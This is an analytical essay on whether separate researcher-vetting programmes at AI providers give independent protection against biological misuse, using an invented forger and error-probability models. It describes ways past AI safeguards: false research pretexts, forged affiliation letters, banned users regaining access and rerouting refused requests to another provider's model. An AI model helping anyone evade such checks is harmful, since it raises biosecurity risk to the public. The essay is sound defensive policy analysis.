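# Do Separate Researcher Checks at Each AI Provider Give Independent Protection?

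## Why AI providers vet researchers, and what independence means

The most capable AI models can help a biologist plan an experiment, work out why it failed, or design a protein that binds to a chosen target. Much of this help would also be useful to someone who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. AI companies therefore restrict what their models will do in these fields, and some relax the restrictions for scientists they have checked. This checking is usually called vetting. Before granting access, a company looks into the applicant's identity, affiliation, qualifications, project and safety arrangements. A provider is a company that offers a model and decides who may use its less restricted version. So far each provider runs its own check, so a scientist who wants this access from two providers applies twice, and two sets of reviewers decide.

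Two reviews may stop a dangerous applicant whom a single review would have missed, or both reviewers may read the same forged document and draw the same wrong conclusion. Which is more likely depends on what the reviewers have in common. People loosely call any two checks run by different companies "independent", which tends to hide what the checks have in common.

### What the restrictions are for, and whom they hinder

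Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. They cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model since superseded, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Even with such advice, an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures, and some experts thought these would remain serious obstacles for a novice.

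There was less room for doubt six months later, when Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its own assessments showed its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". But dangerous and useful work often look alike, so a rule against helping with pathogens or toxins would also block useful research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

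One of Anthropic's main barriers is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and divert anything they judge risky to a less capable model. A classifier can flag harmless content (a false positive) or miss harmful content (a false negative). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked, expecting many false positives but preferring them to a possible catastrophe. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that journalists testing the model saw the question "What are mitochondria" diverted. It also reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found the classifier flagging new coding sessions at practically the first turn.

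In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%, letting through far more everyday questions about health and basic biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

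Better classifiers can avoid refusing the student who asks about mitochondria, but they can do much less for the virologist, because a virologist and an attacker may send identical requests. Asking users for a reason doesn't help either, because anyone can make one up. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers got past filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. To tell the virologist from the attacker, a company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of who the person is and whether the laboratory exists, and it collects this evidence through vetting. Someone who passes gets a less restricted version of the same product. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that are identical except for their safeguards, with the less restricted one reserved for vetted users. OpenAI's programme gives vetted institutions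 more detailed answers in sensitive areas while still blocking help with weapons.

### One check per company, or one check for all

Providers could arrange this vetting in two ways. Each provider could vet researchers itself and ignore the others' decisions, or a central body could vet researchers for all providers, which would all accept its decision.

Published proposals allow for both checks by individual developers and central checks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, calls on developers of biological AI tools to adopt managed access, which would open the riskier tools to "only validated users". NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) ties the strictness of the check to the tool's risk and the type of access offered. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) leaned more towards central checks, with a managed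 platform through which legitimate users would reach such tools. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its own shared platform of data and biological AI tools. Proposals for models with strong hacking skills explicitly include both options. The developer can run the checks, or an independent body can accredit qualified people, which may be wiser where the applicant competes with the developer.

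The most complete design for a central authority covers data rather than models. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) call on the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. The board would write the rules for handling newly produced pathogen data and review the most worrying experiments. Institutional or regional committees would review the rest, on a guaranteed timeline and with a right of appeal.

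*Know Your Scientist* (2026) would instead have research institutions vouch for their own people and take responsibility for vetting them. Several providers could then make separate decisions while relying on the same university's vetting. Separate and merged vetting are therefore better seen as two ends of a range, since companies can share much of their vetting without merging it.

### Three meanings of "independent"

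In an invented example, a man who calls himself Dr Keller applies to two companies for a model with fewer restrictions on virology. He sends each company a forged letter on a real university's letterhead, which describes him as the leader of a small group working on a livestock vaccine. The letter is signed in the name of the real head of department, but the email address beneath the signature belongs to Keller. A reviewer at company A writes to that address, receives a friendly confirmation, and approves him. A week later, a reviewer at company B does the same.

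A and B are separate organisations with different owners, staff and budgets. They compete for customers, and neither knew that Keller had applied to the other. If independence means only this, the two checks were independent.

A and B based their decisions on the same letter and the same mailbox, both of which Keller controlled. A shared input is a record, vendor, document or rule that several checkers rely on, and being separate companies did not prevent A and B from having one.

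Statisticians mean something narrower. Two checkers make independent errors when one checker's mistake about an applicant makes the other's mistake no more and no less likely. Suppose each company wrongly approves one dangerous applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that both go wrong about the same dangerous applicant is the product of the two separate chances:

P(A and B both err) = P(A errs) × P(B errs) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

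That is one in a hundred, because company B would still stop nine in ten of the people A had wrongly let through. Now suppose that every mistake at either company comes from a letter like Keller's, sent to both. Each company's error rate is the same as before, but B now approves everyone A wrongly approved, so both are wrong together one time in ten and the second review catches none of A's mistakes. A mistake that two or more checkers make about the same applicant is called a coincident error, and the value of the second review depends entirely on how rare these errors are.

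Separate information can expose a false applicant. If B's reviewer had ignored the address in the letter and called the department at the number on the university's website, she would have learned that nobody there had heard of Keller. But separate information does not guarantee independent errors. Suppose Keller had stolen the name of a real virologist. Company A reads the letter, and company B looks up the publications, which are genuine. Both reviewers are fooled because they assume that the applicant is the person the records describe.

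Two reviewers' errors could also be close to independent even when both read the same letter. If the letter is a clumsy forgery, with the university's name misspelt at the top, each reviewer might miss it only through tiredness, and one reviewer's tiredness has no bearing on the other's.

The three properties also differ in how easily an outsider can verify them. An outsider can check in a company register whether A and B are separate organisations. Finding out whether they use separate information requires comparing their procedures line by line. Testing whether their errors are independent requires both companies' decisions on the same applicants and a way to learn afterwards which applicants were dangerous. A company that describes its vetting as independent has usually established only that it is a separate organisation.

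### Two kinds of mistake, and layers of protection

Approving Keller was a wrongful admission, meaning that the company let in an applicant it should have refused. A wrongful refusal is the opposite mistake, such as turning away a real virologist because she works at a small institute in a country whose institutions the reviewer doesn't know. These mistakes resemble the classifier's false negatives and false positives, but a classifier judges a single request, while a reviewer's decision about a person may cover a year of requests. A reviewer who demands more proof will generally make fewer wrongful admissions and more wrongful refusals. Comparing the two arrangements only on wrongful admissions would therefore favor the stricter one, and comparing them only on wrongful refusals would favor the laxer one.

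Two companies can make the same error, of either kind. If both check applicants against the same list of well-known universities, both will refuse the virologist from the small institute, so applying to the second company won't help her.

Supporters of several checks often appeal to defence in depth, which means layering protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *Know Your Scientist* proposes such a scheme, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. Institutions vouch for users, software screens the biological sequences that the model generates, and longer-term monitoring looks for activity that does not fit the user's declared research purpose. According to the paper, each of these tiers has independent security value.

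Keller's case is a test of that claim. If he invents his research project, he can invent one that covers the work he really means to do, and monitoring against the declared purpose will then find little wrong. The same lie weakens both the vetting and the monitoring. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards. Sequence screening is less vulnerable to the lie because it examines what the model produced and doesn't depend on what Keller says about himself.

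Separate vetting by several providers is defence in depth only if an applicant has to satisfy every provider before he can do harm. If one company's model is enough for his purpose, he needs only one approval, and a second provider gives him another chance to get it.

### The case for separate checks and the case for one

Different reviewers notice different things. One company may care most about laboratory biosafety, another about the security of the applicant's computers, and a third may check applications by telephone. Separate decisions also limit the effect of a single mistake. If company A accepts Keller's letter, he gets access only to A's model, whereas a central body's acceptance would give him access to every provider's. The difference matters less if A's model can do all he needs. The benefit to honest applicants is clearer, because a scientist whom one company wrongly refuses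 can try another. Bloomfield and colleagues favour a central board, but they describe problems with the US National Institutes of Health committees that decide which researchers may use people's genetic data. Decisions can take months, scientists have complained that some look arbitrary, and an appeal is difficult or impossible. Those committees protect patients' privacy and don't deal with AI models, but a researcher with nowhere else to apply would be in much the same position.

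But reviewers who work separately may have learned the same habits and may buy the same background checks, in which case the extra reviews add cost but little protection. Engineers once had similar hopes for software written in several versions by separate teams. Companies might well use AI agents to read applications, which could make the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents built on the same base model may fail in correlated ways, though they add that evidence from deployed systems is limited. Companies that compete for customers also have some reason to be lenient. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter for pathogen data, with rules clear enough that similar cases are treated alike, and they object to leaving individual developers to make such judgements in isolation. A central body could fund one thorough inquiry, including a phone call, with the money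 three companies spend on three quick readings of a letter. It would also see every application, so it could notice when references for four different scientists at four different companies had all come from one mailbox.

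## What AI providers check and which sources they share

The requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for life scientists show much of what someone like Keller would have to forge, and how much of it he could reuse in a second application. They show less about what reviewers do with an application, which may be where two companies differ most.

### What the programmes ask for

OpenAI offers life scientists three access routes. The best documented is Trusted Access for Biology Research, which lets vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the person applying to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research purpose must also be consistent with the institution's mission, as a livestock vaccine would be for a veterinary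 school. OpenAI can ask for further documents before it approves an application and for as long as access lasts.

OpenAI's programme accepts a broad range of work, including drug and vaccine development, public health, genomics, supervised teaching and due diligence in the life sciences. But an organisation may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application, so OpenAI can compare later use with that application.

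The application is also a contract in which the organisation warrants that its answers are true and agrees to report any material change. A false answer is a material breach. A checklist covers the organisation's internal controls: channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access. It must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot lawfully agree to this.

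A university with lawyers and a reputation has good reason to take such terms seriously. Keller would have much less reason to worry about them, because he would be signing for a university that had never heard of him. The requirement that applicants have authority to apply might stop him, since he would have to pass for someone who can bind the university to a contract, which is harder than passing for the leader of a small group. Whether it does depends on how OpenAI verifies that authority, which its terms do not specify.

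The second route, OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement. They request an application through their account representative, and reviewers consider their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. An existing customer relationship may be useful evidence, because OpenAI may already have dealt with the institution's staff and been paid from its accounts. A rival provider wouldn't have that history. The third route is a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers to organisations that need its most capable biology models.

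Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government and launched in September 2026. The program has separate grants for Standard Use and High-risk Use. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all the model's other safeguards stay in place. The first participants had already enrolled when Anthropic announced the model, but only certain US organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

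The table compares the conditions in OpenAI's published terms with those in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1.

| Programme | Who may apply | What the company examines | Who supplies the information | Length of access | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, purpose, internal controls | The applicant and the institution | No fixed term stated | The institution reports misuse and changes to its answers; OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend access |
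| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security, intended use | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI monitors for abuse and still blocks help with weapons |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals; at first only in US organisations | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Safeguards outside professional life-science research remain |

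The length of access matters because an approval can become wrong within months, such as when a postdoctoral researcher leaves, a project changes direction, or a laboratory loses its safety officer. OpenAI's terms deal with this mainly by requiring the institution to report the change. If the institution forgets or doesn't know about the change, the approval stands until OpenAI asks for new documents or notices something in how people are using the model.

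The programmes also grant different things. OpenAI's Trusted Access covers its mainline models, GPT-Rosalind is a more capable biology model, and Anthropic separates standard from high-risk use. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access, so that a security team can apply for the level that suits its work. If one company approves a virologist and another refuses her, the reviewers may not have disagreed, because one may have been asked about routine data analysis and the other about experiments on a dangerous virus. Anyone comparing the companies' decisions would first have to check that they concern the same kind of access.

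### Which inputs the companies share

If a real university applies to both companies on behalf of the same virology group, the same research office will probably complete both applications. It will describe the same project, cite the same biosafety arrangements and name the same people. If one of those people invented his doctorate and the office does not know, neither company will learn it from the forms, however carefully its reviewers read them.

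The dependence is greatest where a provider leaves the choice of users to the institution. Anthropic offers scientists a discounted subscription after verifying that the applicant is a principal investigator (the head of a laboratory) at an academic or non-profit institution. The principal investigator then adds the other members of the laboratory. For another scheme, which gives researchers free credits, Anthropic checks the team's credentials and institution and screens the proposed research for harmful applications. Neither scheme loosens the restrictions on biology, so a mistake in either does little harm. But a programme that did loosen them and let a principal investigator choose the users would rely on one professor's judgement of her own staff. A second provider that delegated to the same professor would get the same list of names.

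Other inputs are harder to classify because the answer depends largely on steps the companies do not describe in these documents. The next table marks each input as shared, separate or undisclosed for a scientist who applies to both companies.

| Input | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The institution's statements about people, project and safety | Shared | One institution is the source for both companies, even if the forms differ |
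| The institution's background checks on its staff | Shared | Its personnel office checks an employee once |
| The identity vendor | Undisclosed for the life-science programmes | Both companies use Persona for other checks |
| Government advice or records | Undisclosed | The US government helped to develop Anthropic's programme, but Anthropic's announcement leaves its part in individual decisions open |
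| Calls and searches by the company's own reviewers | Undisclosed | Neither company describes them in these documents |
| Monitoring of use | Separate | Each company sees what people do with its own models |
| Findings about misuse | Shared in some cases | Anthropic passes some of its findings to other AI companies |

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a company that checks identity documents for other businesses. *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic uses Persona for "a few use cases", but does not name the life-science programme among them. Users photograph an original, physical government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes, and anyone who fails can try again or ask Anthropic to look into it. OpenAI uses Persona for some identity or age checks. This does not show that Persona checks applicants to either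 company's life-science programme.

If the second company also used Persona, its protection against stolen identities would be weaker, but its protection against false job claims would barely change. In the original example, Keller could apply under his own name with his own passport, and an identity check would correctly confirm who he is. His lie is in the letter about his job. Persona's check for Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges or student cards as identification, and it isn't designed to establish where someone works. In the other version of the example, Keller steals the name of a real virologist, so he needs a convincing passport in that name with his own photo. That is a serious obstacle, but a forgery good enough to pass Persona's check once would have a fair chance of passing it again for the second company.

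Sharing a vendor could also cause problems for honest people. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, but it doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs. A scientist whose only current document doesn't meet those rules would have the same problem at any provider with the same rules. However, Persona follows each client's instructions, so another client could choose different rules.

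A shared vendor could also catch what neither company would see alone, such as one face appearing under two names. Anthropic's privacy commitments make this less likely. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic says it doesn't share the data with anyone else unless the law requires it. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention, but Anthropic doesn't explain whether that includes comparing applicants across clients. Two companies could therefore have the same weakness because they use the same vendor, without learning from each other's cases.

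Monitoring is more likely to give each provider separate information. OpenAI and Anthropic each see what a scientist asks their own models, and those records do not come from her university or the form she filled in. A company might approve someone based on a false description and discover months later, from the work itself, that it was false. Monitoring can then shorten the time in which a wrongly approved person does damage, though it does not improve the original decision.

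When providers keep separate records, each can also have an incomplete picture of a user's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which a studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users were mostly talking to AI personas. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third made the profile pictures. No single conversation with Claude showed the deception. Similarly, if a biologist designed an experiment with one company's model and analysed the results with another's, each company would have a record of only half the project, even if she had nothing to hide.

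There is also some pressure to return monitoring to the customer. Anthropic is introducing a system for businesses called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps their data in cloud storage that they control. By default, the customer is responsible for any human review of that data. This protects trade secrets and patients' records. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether participants in the life-science programme will use the system. If they do, the institution that vouched for a scientist would also review her use of the model. This would weaken one of the few sources of information that do not depend on the institution. OpenAI's 24-hour rule also depends on the institution, because a report is made only if somebody there notices a problem and is willing to admit it.

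### Real scientists whose purpose remained unclear

The lies discussed so far are about facts that a reviewer could in principle check. An applicant who truthfully describes their name, job and project is a harder case.

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

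In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Similar work can help develop vaccines and treatments. In the second case, a researcher at what looked like a credible institution spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. The third case was another grant application, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One of these researchers explicitly aimed to find new painkillers and other medicines, but used Claude to build a collection of molecules that included some that act on targets linked to paralysis.

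Confirming who was doing the work could not establish what it was for. The third project aimed to identify viral genes that shut down part of the body's defences, and to show that deleting one of them made the virus milder in mice. As Anthropic points out, this knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to weaken a virus and to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the same function. If the scientist had applied openly for access and told the truth throughout, a reviewer could have verified the passport, the laboratory and the project itself, but still would not have known the work's purpose.

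Asking the scientist directly might not help either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director until he defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion into an inner circle. An interviewer from an AI company could have correctly judged a researcher outside that circle to be sincere, and an interviewer from a second company would have reached the same conclusion for the same reason.

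That would be a coincident error without any shared vendor or copied letter. Both companies would be wrong because neither had access to the evidence that could have corrected them. A second provider is more likely to catch a forgery, where there is a fact to find, than to discover a purpose that the applicant herself doesn't know.

The five cases show that scientific credentials are poor evidence of intent, which would be a problem for even a careful vetting programme. They do not show that a vetting programme failed, because Anthropic does not describe any of these users as having passed one. The users were using its ordinary models from regions where it does not offer its service. The biological cases did not involve Mythos, the model reserved for vetted users, and Anthropic had banned accounts in several of them before its life-science programme began.

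Credentials are still useful, because an affiliation can give a reviewer reason for suspicion even when it can't give her reason for trust. In the chikungunya case, the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That mismatch was one reason Anthropic investigated further. But refusing everyone at institutions of adversarial states would block many harmless projects in order to stop a few worrying ones. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with such institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

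Anthropic concludes from its cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas. It wants these programmes to draw on evidence about the account and the institution, and to keep enough data for the company to notice misuse. The claim about classifiers is convincing. Anthropic's classifier did little to impede the toxin and venom projects, since it was built to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new molecules. The case for trusted-user programmes needs more support, because vetting has some of the same difficulty. Anthropic's investigators could not say that anyone intended harm even though they had the scientists' conversations with Claude, which gave them more evidence than a reviewer gets from an application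 form.

A better argument for vetting is that it makes somebody answerable. A named scientist at a named institution has a job to lose, and the institution has agreed to supervise the work and report problems. This can deter misuse even if nobody knows what the scientist intends. It works less well if the institution itself is behind the misuse, as it would have been in Biopreparat's case, and a second provider that relied on the same institution would gain no protection from its promises.

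The fifth case suggests what monitoring can add. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins deliberately vague. Anthropic could see this instruction, but someone who read only the finished reports would not have known what had been left out. The instruction doesn't establish why the researcher wanted the details hidden, and there could be innocent reasons, such as protecting unpublished work. But no reviewer could have learned of it from the institution's paperwork, and another AI company would have known only if Anthropic had shared it.

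### What the companies tell each other

Anthropic shares some of what it finds. In the chikungunya case, it gave its findings to the affected AI companies and to government authorities. When its investigators found people developing conventional weapons on several companies' platforms, they told the other companies so they could act too. They also sent details of the dating-app operation to the providers whose models it had used. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion.

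The chikungunya case also shows why other companies need to know about such cases. Some of the requests that Claude refused went to a competitor's more permissive model, and the competitor could hardly have recognised the pattern from the requests it received alone.

All these disclosures followed an investigation into misuse. Earlier warnings would help vetting, for example a warning that an applicant had sent a forged letter to another company the week before. Neither OpenAI's terms for its biology programmes nor Anthropic's announcement of its own includes a commitment to tell other providers about refused applicants. An institution that discovers misuse under OpenAI's programme must tell OpenAI, but the terms do not require OpenAI to tell anyone else. If company A rejected Keller for his forged letter, company B could receive the same letter the next morning without knowing about the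 rejection.

Companies' public reports are of little use for this purpose. Anthropic lists web domains and other technical traces of the dating-app operation, which another company can search for in its own records, but for the biological cases it withholds the institutions, the countries and many of the scientific details. That is fair to people it does not accuse of meaning harm, but a reviewer at another company could not recognise them from the account. Even private warnings can go out of date quickly. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days.

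Sharing more would also change the kind of protection that separate providers give. Suppose Anthropic wrongly concludes that a virologist has misused Claude and tells OpenAI, which then refuses her without investigating. Both companies have made the same mistake, and she has lost the benefit of being able to apply elsewhere. The risk is larger if the warning contains only a name and a verdict, because OpenAI would then in effect be letting Anthropic decide. The risk is smaller if Anthropic includes evidence that OpenAI can examine, such as a letter it suspects is forged, which would give OpenAI a reason to make a telephone call it might otherwise have skipped.

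No published study appears to measure how often different AI providers misjudge the same applicant. We cannot estimate this rate from the five biological cases, because they came from investigations of suspicious activity and not from a sample of people who had applied for access. A company could not calculate it from its own records either, because a successful deception will look like a correct approval.

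The companies could test part of this. With their agreement, an outside group could send both the same set of invented applications, some with forged letters and others with stolen names, and count how many each company approved and how many both approved. The fewer of the first company's mistakes the second repeated, the more protection its check would add. This test would measure only how well reviewers detect false documents and identities, not how often both companies approve a real scientist, with real credentials and a real project, who intends to use the results to harm people. Wrongful refusals would be easier to study, since honest scientists who had applied to both companies could report the results.

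## How the chance of a wrongful admission changes with the number of providers

Suppose such a test found that each company wrongly approved 5% of dangerous applicants, and that the companies' errors were independent. Whether a second company, or a fourth, makes anyone safer would still depend on whether Keller needs one approval or all of them.

At present, a researcher needs only one company's approval to start using that company's model, and the terms of OpenAI's biology programme do not mention other providers' decisions.

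### One approval or all of them

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studied the same problem in economics, with investment projects in place of applicants. It compared two organisations, each with two managers who sometimes misjudge a project. In the first, either manager can accept a project, and whatever one rejects goes to the other. In the second, both must accept it. The first corresponds to alternative approvals, where any one provider's approval is enough, and the second to successive checks, where the applicant must pass every check.

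Let p be the chance that a provider wrongly approves a dangerous applicant. Assume that p is the same everywhere and that errors are independent. With two providers, the first approves him with probability p. If it refuses, which has probability 1 − p, the second approves him with probability p. His chance of getting in somewhere is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). With more providers it is easier to start from the chance that he fails. All n providers refuse him with probability (1 − p)^n, and in every other case he gets in somewhere:

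P(at least one provider approves) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For all n to approve him, the same mistake has to happen n times:

P(every provider approves) = p^n

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses both formulas for organisations of any size. As the number of providers grows, the chance that at least one admits a dangerous applicant rises towards 100%, while the chance that all of them do falls towards zero. If each provider independently has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting him, his chance of getting in somewhere is 9.75% with two providers, about 40% with ten and about 51% with fourteen.

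This can happen even when no reviewer is careless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a general version in which several people who all want the common good can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is optimal.

### Four providers and one central body

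If four providers each wrongly approve 5% of dangerous applicants and Keller applies to all of them, the chance that all four refuse him is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so there is an 18.5% chance that at least one approves him. The chance that all four approve him is 0.05^4, or 0.000625%, which is one in 160,000.

If a central body with the same 5% error rate decides for all four providers, Keller gets either every model or none. His chance of getting at least one model and his chance of getting all of them are therefore both 5%. Four separate providers that always made identical errors would produce the same result.

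The expected number of wrongful admissions is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per dangerous applicant in either arrangement, because averages add up the same way whether or not the errors are connected. The arrangements differ in how many people are wrongly admitted. Among 1,000 dangerous applicants, the four independent providers would make 200 wrongful admissions across about 185 people, with 171 admitted by one provider and 14 by two or more. The central body would also make 200, but these would go to only 50 people, who would each have access to all four models.

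If one model is enough to do harm, the separate providers let through 185 dangerous people and the central body lets through 50. If the work takes two models, perhaps because one is better at designing proteins and another at planning experiments, the separate providers give only 14 of them the access they need, while the central body still gives it to 50. With independent checks, one mistake opens only one provider's models, but the chance that some provider makes a mistake is higher. Because competing companies sell broadly similar general-purpose models, it seems more likely that one model would be enough, and in that case the central body does better.

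The central body does much better. The chance that someone is wrongly admitted somewhere is the same under both arrangements only when the central body's error rate reaches 18.5%, almost four times that of each provider. Even then, the central body would do more damage in another way, because all 185 people wrongly admitted would have access to every model. To match a central body with a 5% error rate, each separate provider would have to cut its own error rate to about 1.3%.

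### Letting one refusal bind everyone

Providers could keep their separate checks and agree that if one refuses an applicant, they all will. Keller would then need approval from all four, and his chance of getting in anywhere would fall from 18.5% to 0.000625%.

The same rule applies to honest applicants. Suppose each provider wrongly refuses 10% of them, again independently. A virologist passes all four checks with probability 0.9^4, or 65.6%, so she has a 34.4% chance of losing access everywhere. Without the rule, she would lose access everywhere only if all four refused her, a chance of one in 10,000.

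A compromise is to require only some of the approvals. Sah and Stiglitz analyse such committees, and their formula gives the third row of the table, where any two of the four approvals give an applicant access to all four models. The table assumes independent errors, a 5% rate of wrongful admission, a 10% rate of wrongful refusal, and applicants who apply to every provider.

| Arrangement | Dangerous applicant gets in somewhere | Dangerous applicant gets in everywhere | Honest applicant gets in nowhere |
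|---|---|---|---|
| Four providers, each deciding for itself | 18.5% | 0.000625% | 0.01% |
| One central body | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Any two approvals open all four models | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.37% |
| Any refusal binds all four providers | 0.000625% | 0.000625% | 34.4% |

The two-approval rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the central body, which is the best argument in these calculations for having several checkers. It combines the providers' judgements, whereas under the rules in the first and last rows a single provider can decide the outcome. But the advantage depends on the reviewers making errors independently. If the same forged letter fools all four, requiring two approvals stops no more forgers than requiring one.

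A company could try something similar on its own by requiring two reviewers to approve each applicant. If four companies did this without sharing their decisions, Keller's chance of being admitted by at least one would be about 1%, and an honest applicant's chance of being rejected by all four would be 0.13%. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would screen almost perfectly as long as each checker does better than chance, and that only the cost prevents it. Their result requires the checkers to judge independently, which two colleagues reading the same form may not do.

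Binding refusals produce the result in the last row only if all four providers must review every applicant before any of them grants access. Otherwise Keller can apply to just one company, and the other three never get a chance to refuse him. He then gets in 5% of the time, as he would with a central body. Honest scientists would also have reason to apply to only one, because each further application would risk the access they already had.

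Wrongful refusals that follow a person from one organisation to the next already worry people who study hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of a job applicant who eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Applying elsewhere couldn't help him. Binding refusals would put a virologist in a worse position, because any of four reviewers could shut her out. (How real exchanges of adverse records handle such cases is a separate matter.)

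How much wrongful refusal is worth accepting depends on how many applicants are dangerous and how much harm they could do. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring every reviewer to approve becomes more attractive as the share of bad cases rises, and as the loss from accepting a bad case grows relative to the gain from accepting a good one. If, for illustration, there were 1,000 honest applicants for every dangerous one, moving from separate decisions to a central body would shut out about 740 honest scientists for each dangerous applicant it stopped. Moving from the central body to binding refusals would shut out a further 4,900 for each additional dangerous applicant stopped. The first trade-off may be acceptable if the danger is a pandemic. The second is much harder to defend, because some of those scientists would be working on vaccines and treatments for the same diseases.

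### Unequal providers and persistent applicants

Providers will not all have the same error rate. When the rates differ, the chance that every provider refuses Keller is the product of their individual chances of refusing him. With three providers at 5% and one at 30%, at least one admits him 40% of the time. Halving the error rates of the three careful providers lowers that only to 35%, while improving the lax one to 5% lowers it to 18.5%. Under alternative approvals, the overall chance can never be lower than the laxest provider's error rate, so money spent on better vetting does the most good at the company that vets worst, which may also be the company least willing to spend it.

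The models will also differ in how useful they are. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported a score of 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not measure help with weapons, but a gap like this could mean that only one provider's model is good enough for what Keller wants. In that case n is one, however many companies there are, and separate vetting gives him the same 5% chance as a central body would. As competitors' models become good enough too, n rises and the central body's advantage grows.

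Counting companies can also overstate how many chances Keller has, because one company's approvals can cover different kinds of access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation approved for GPT-Rosalind needs separate approval to use it through the programming interface.

The formulas also assume that everyone applies to every provider, but many honest people won't. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that 84% of 3.4 million job seekers screened by one vendor's algorithms had made only one application through that vendor. A virologist with a grant deadline might likewise take one refusal as final, and her chance of ending up with nothing would then be 10% instead of 0.01%. Keller has more reason to keep trying, so separate decisions would give him the full benefit of four attempts and her almost none.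 Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find the same tendency in a mathematical model of hiring and college admissions. Applying widely helps much more when organisations evaluate people independently than when they share one evaluation, because an applicant needs only one score above the threshold.

Keller may also get better with practice. If each refusal shows him which document looked wrong, his chance of being admitted might be 5% at the first company, 10% at the second, 15% at the third and 20% at the fourth. These invented figures would give him a 42% chance of getting in somewhere, more than twice what the formula predicts. Repeated attempts can also help applicants who must pass every check. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) analyses applicants who must pass a series of tests and can alter how they appear to them. Such applicants can find it easier to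 pass the tests one after another than all at once.

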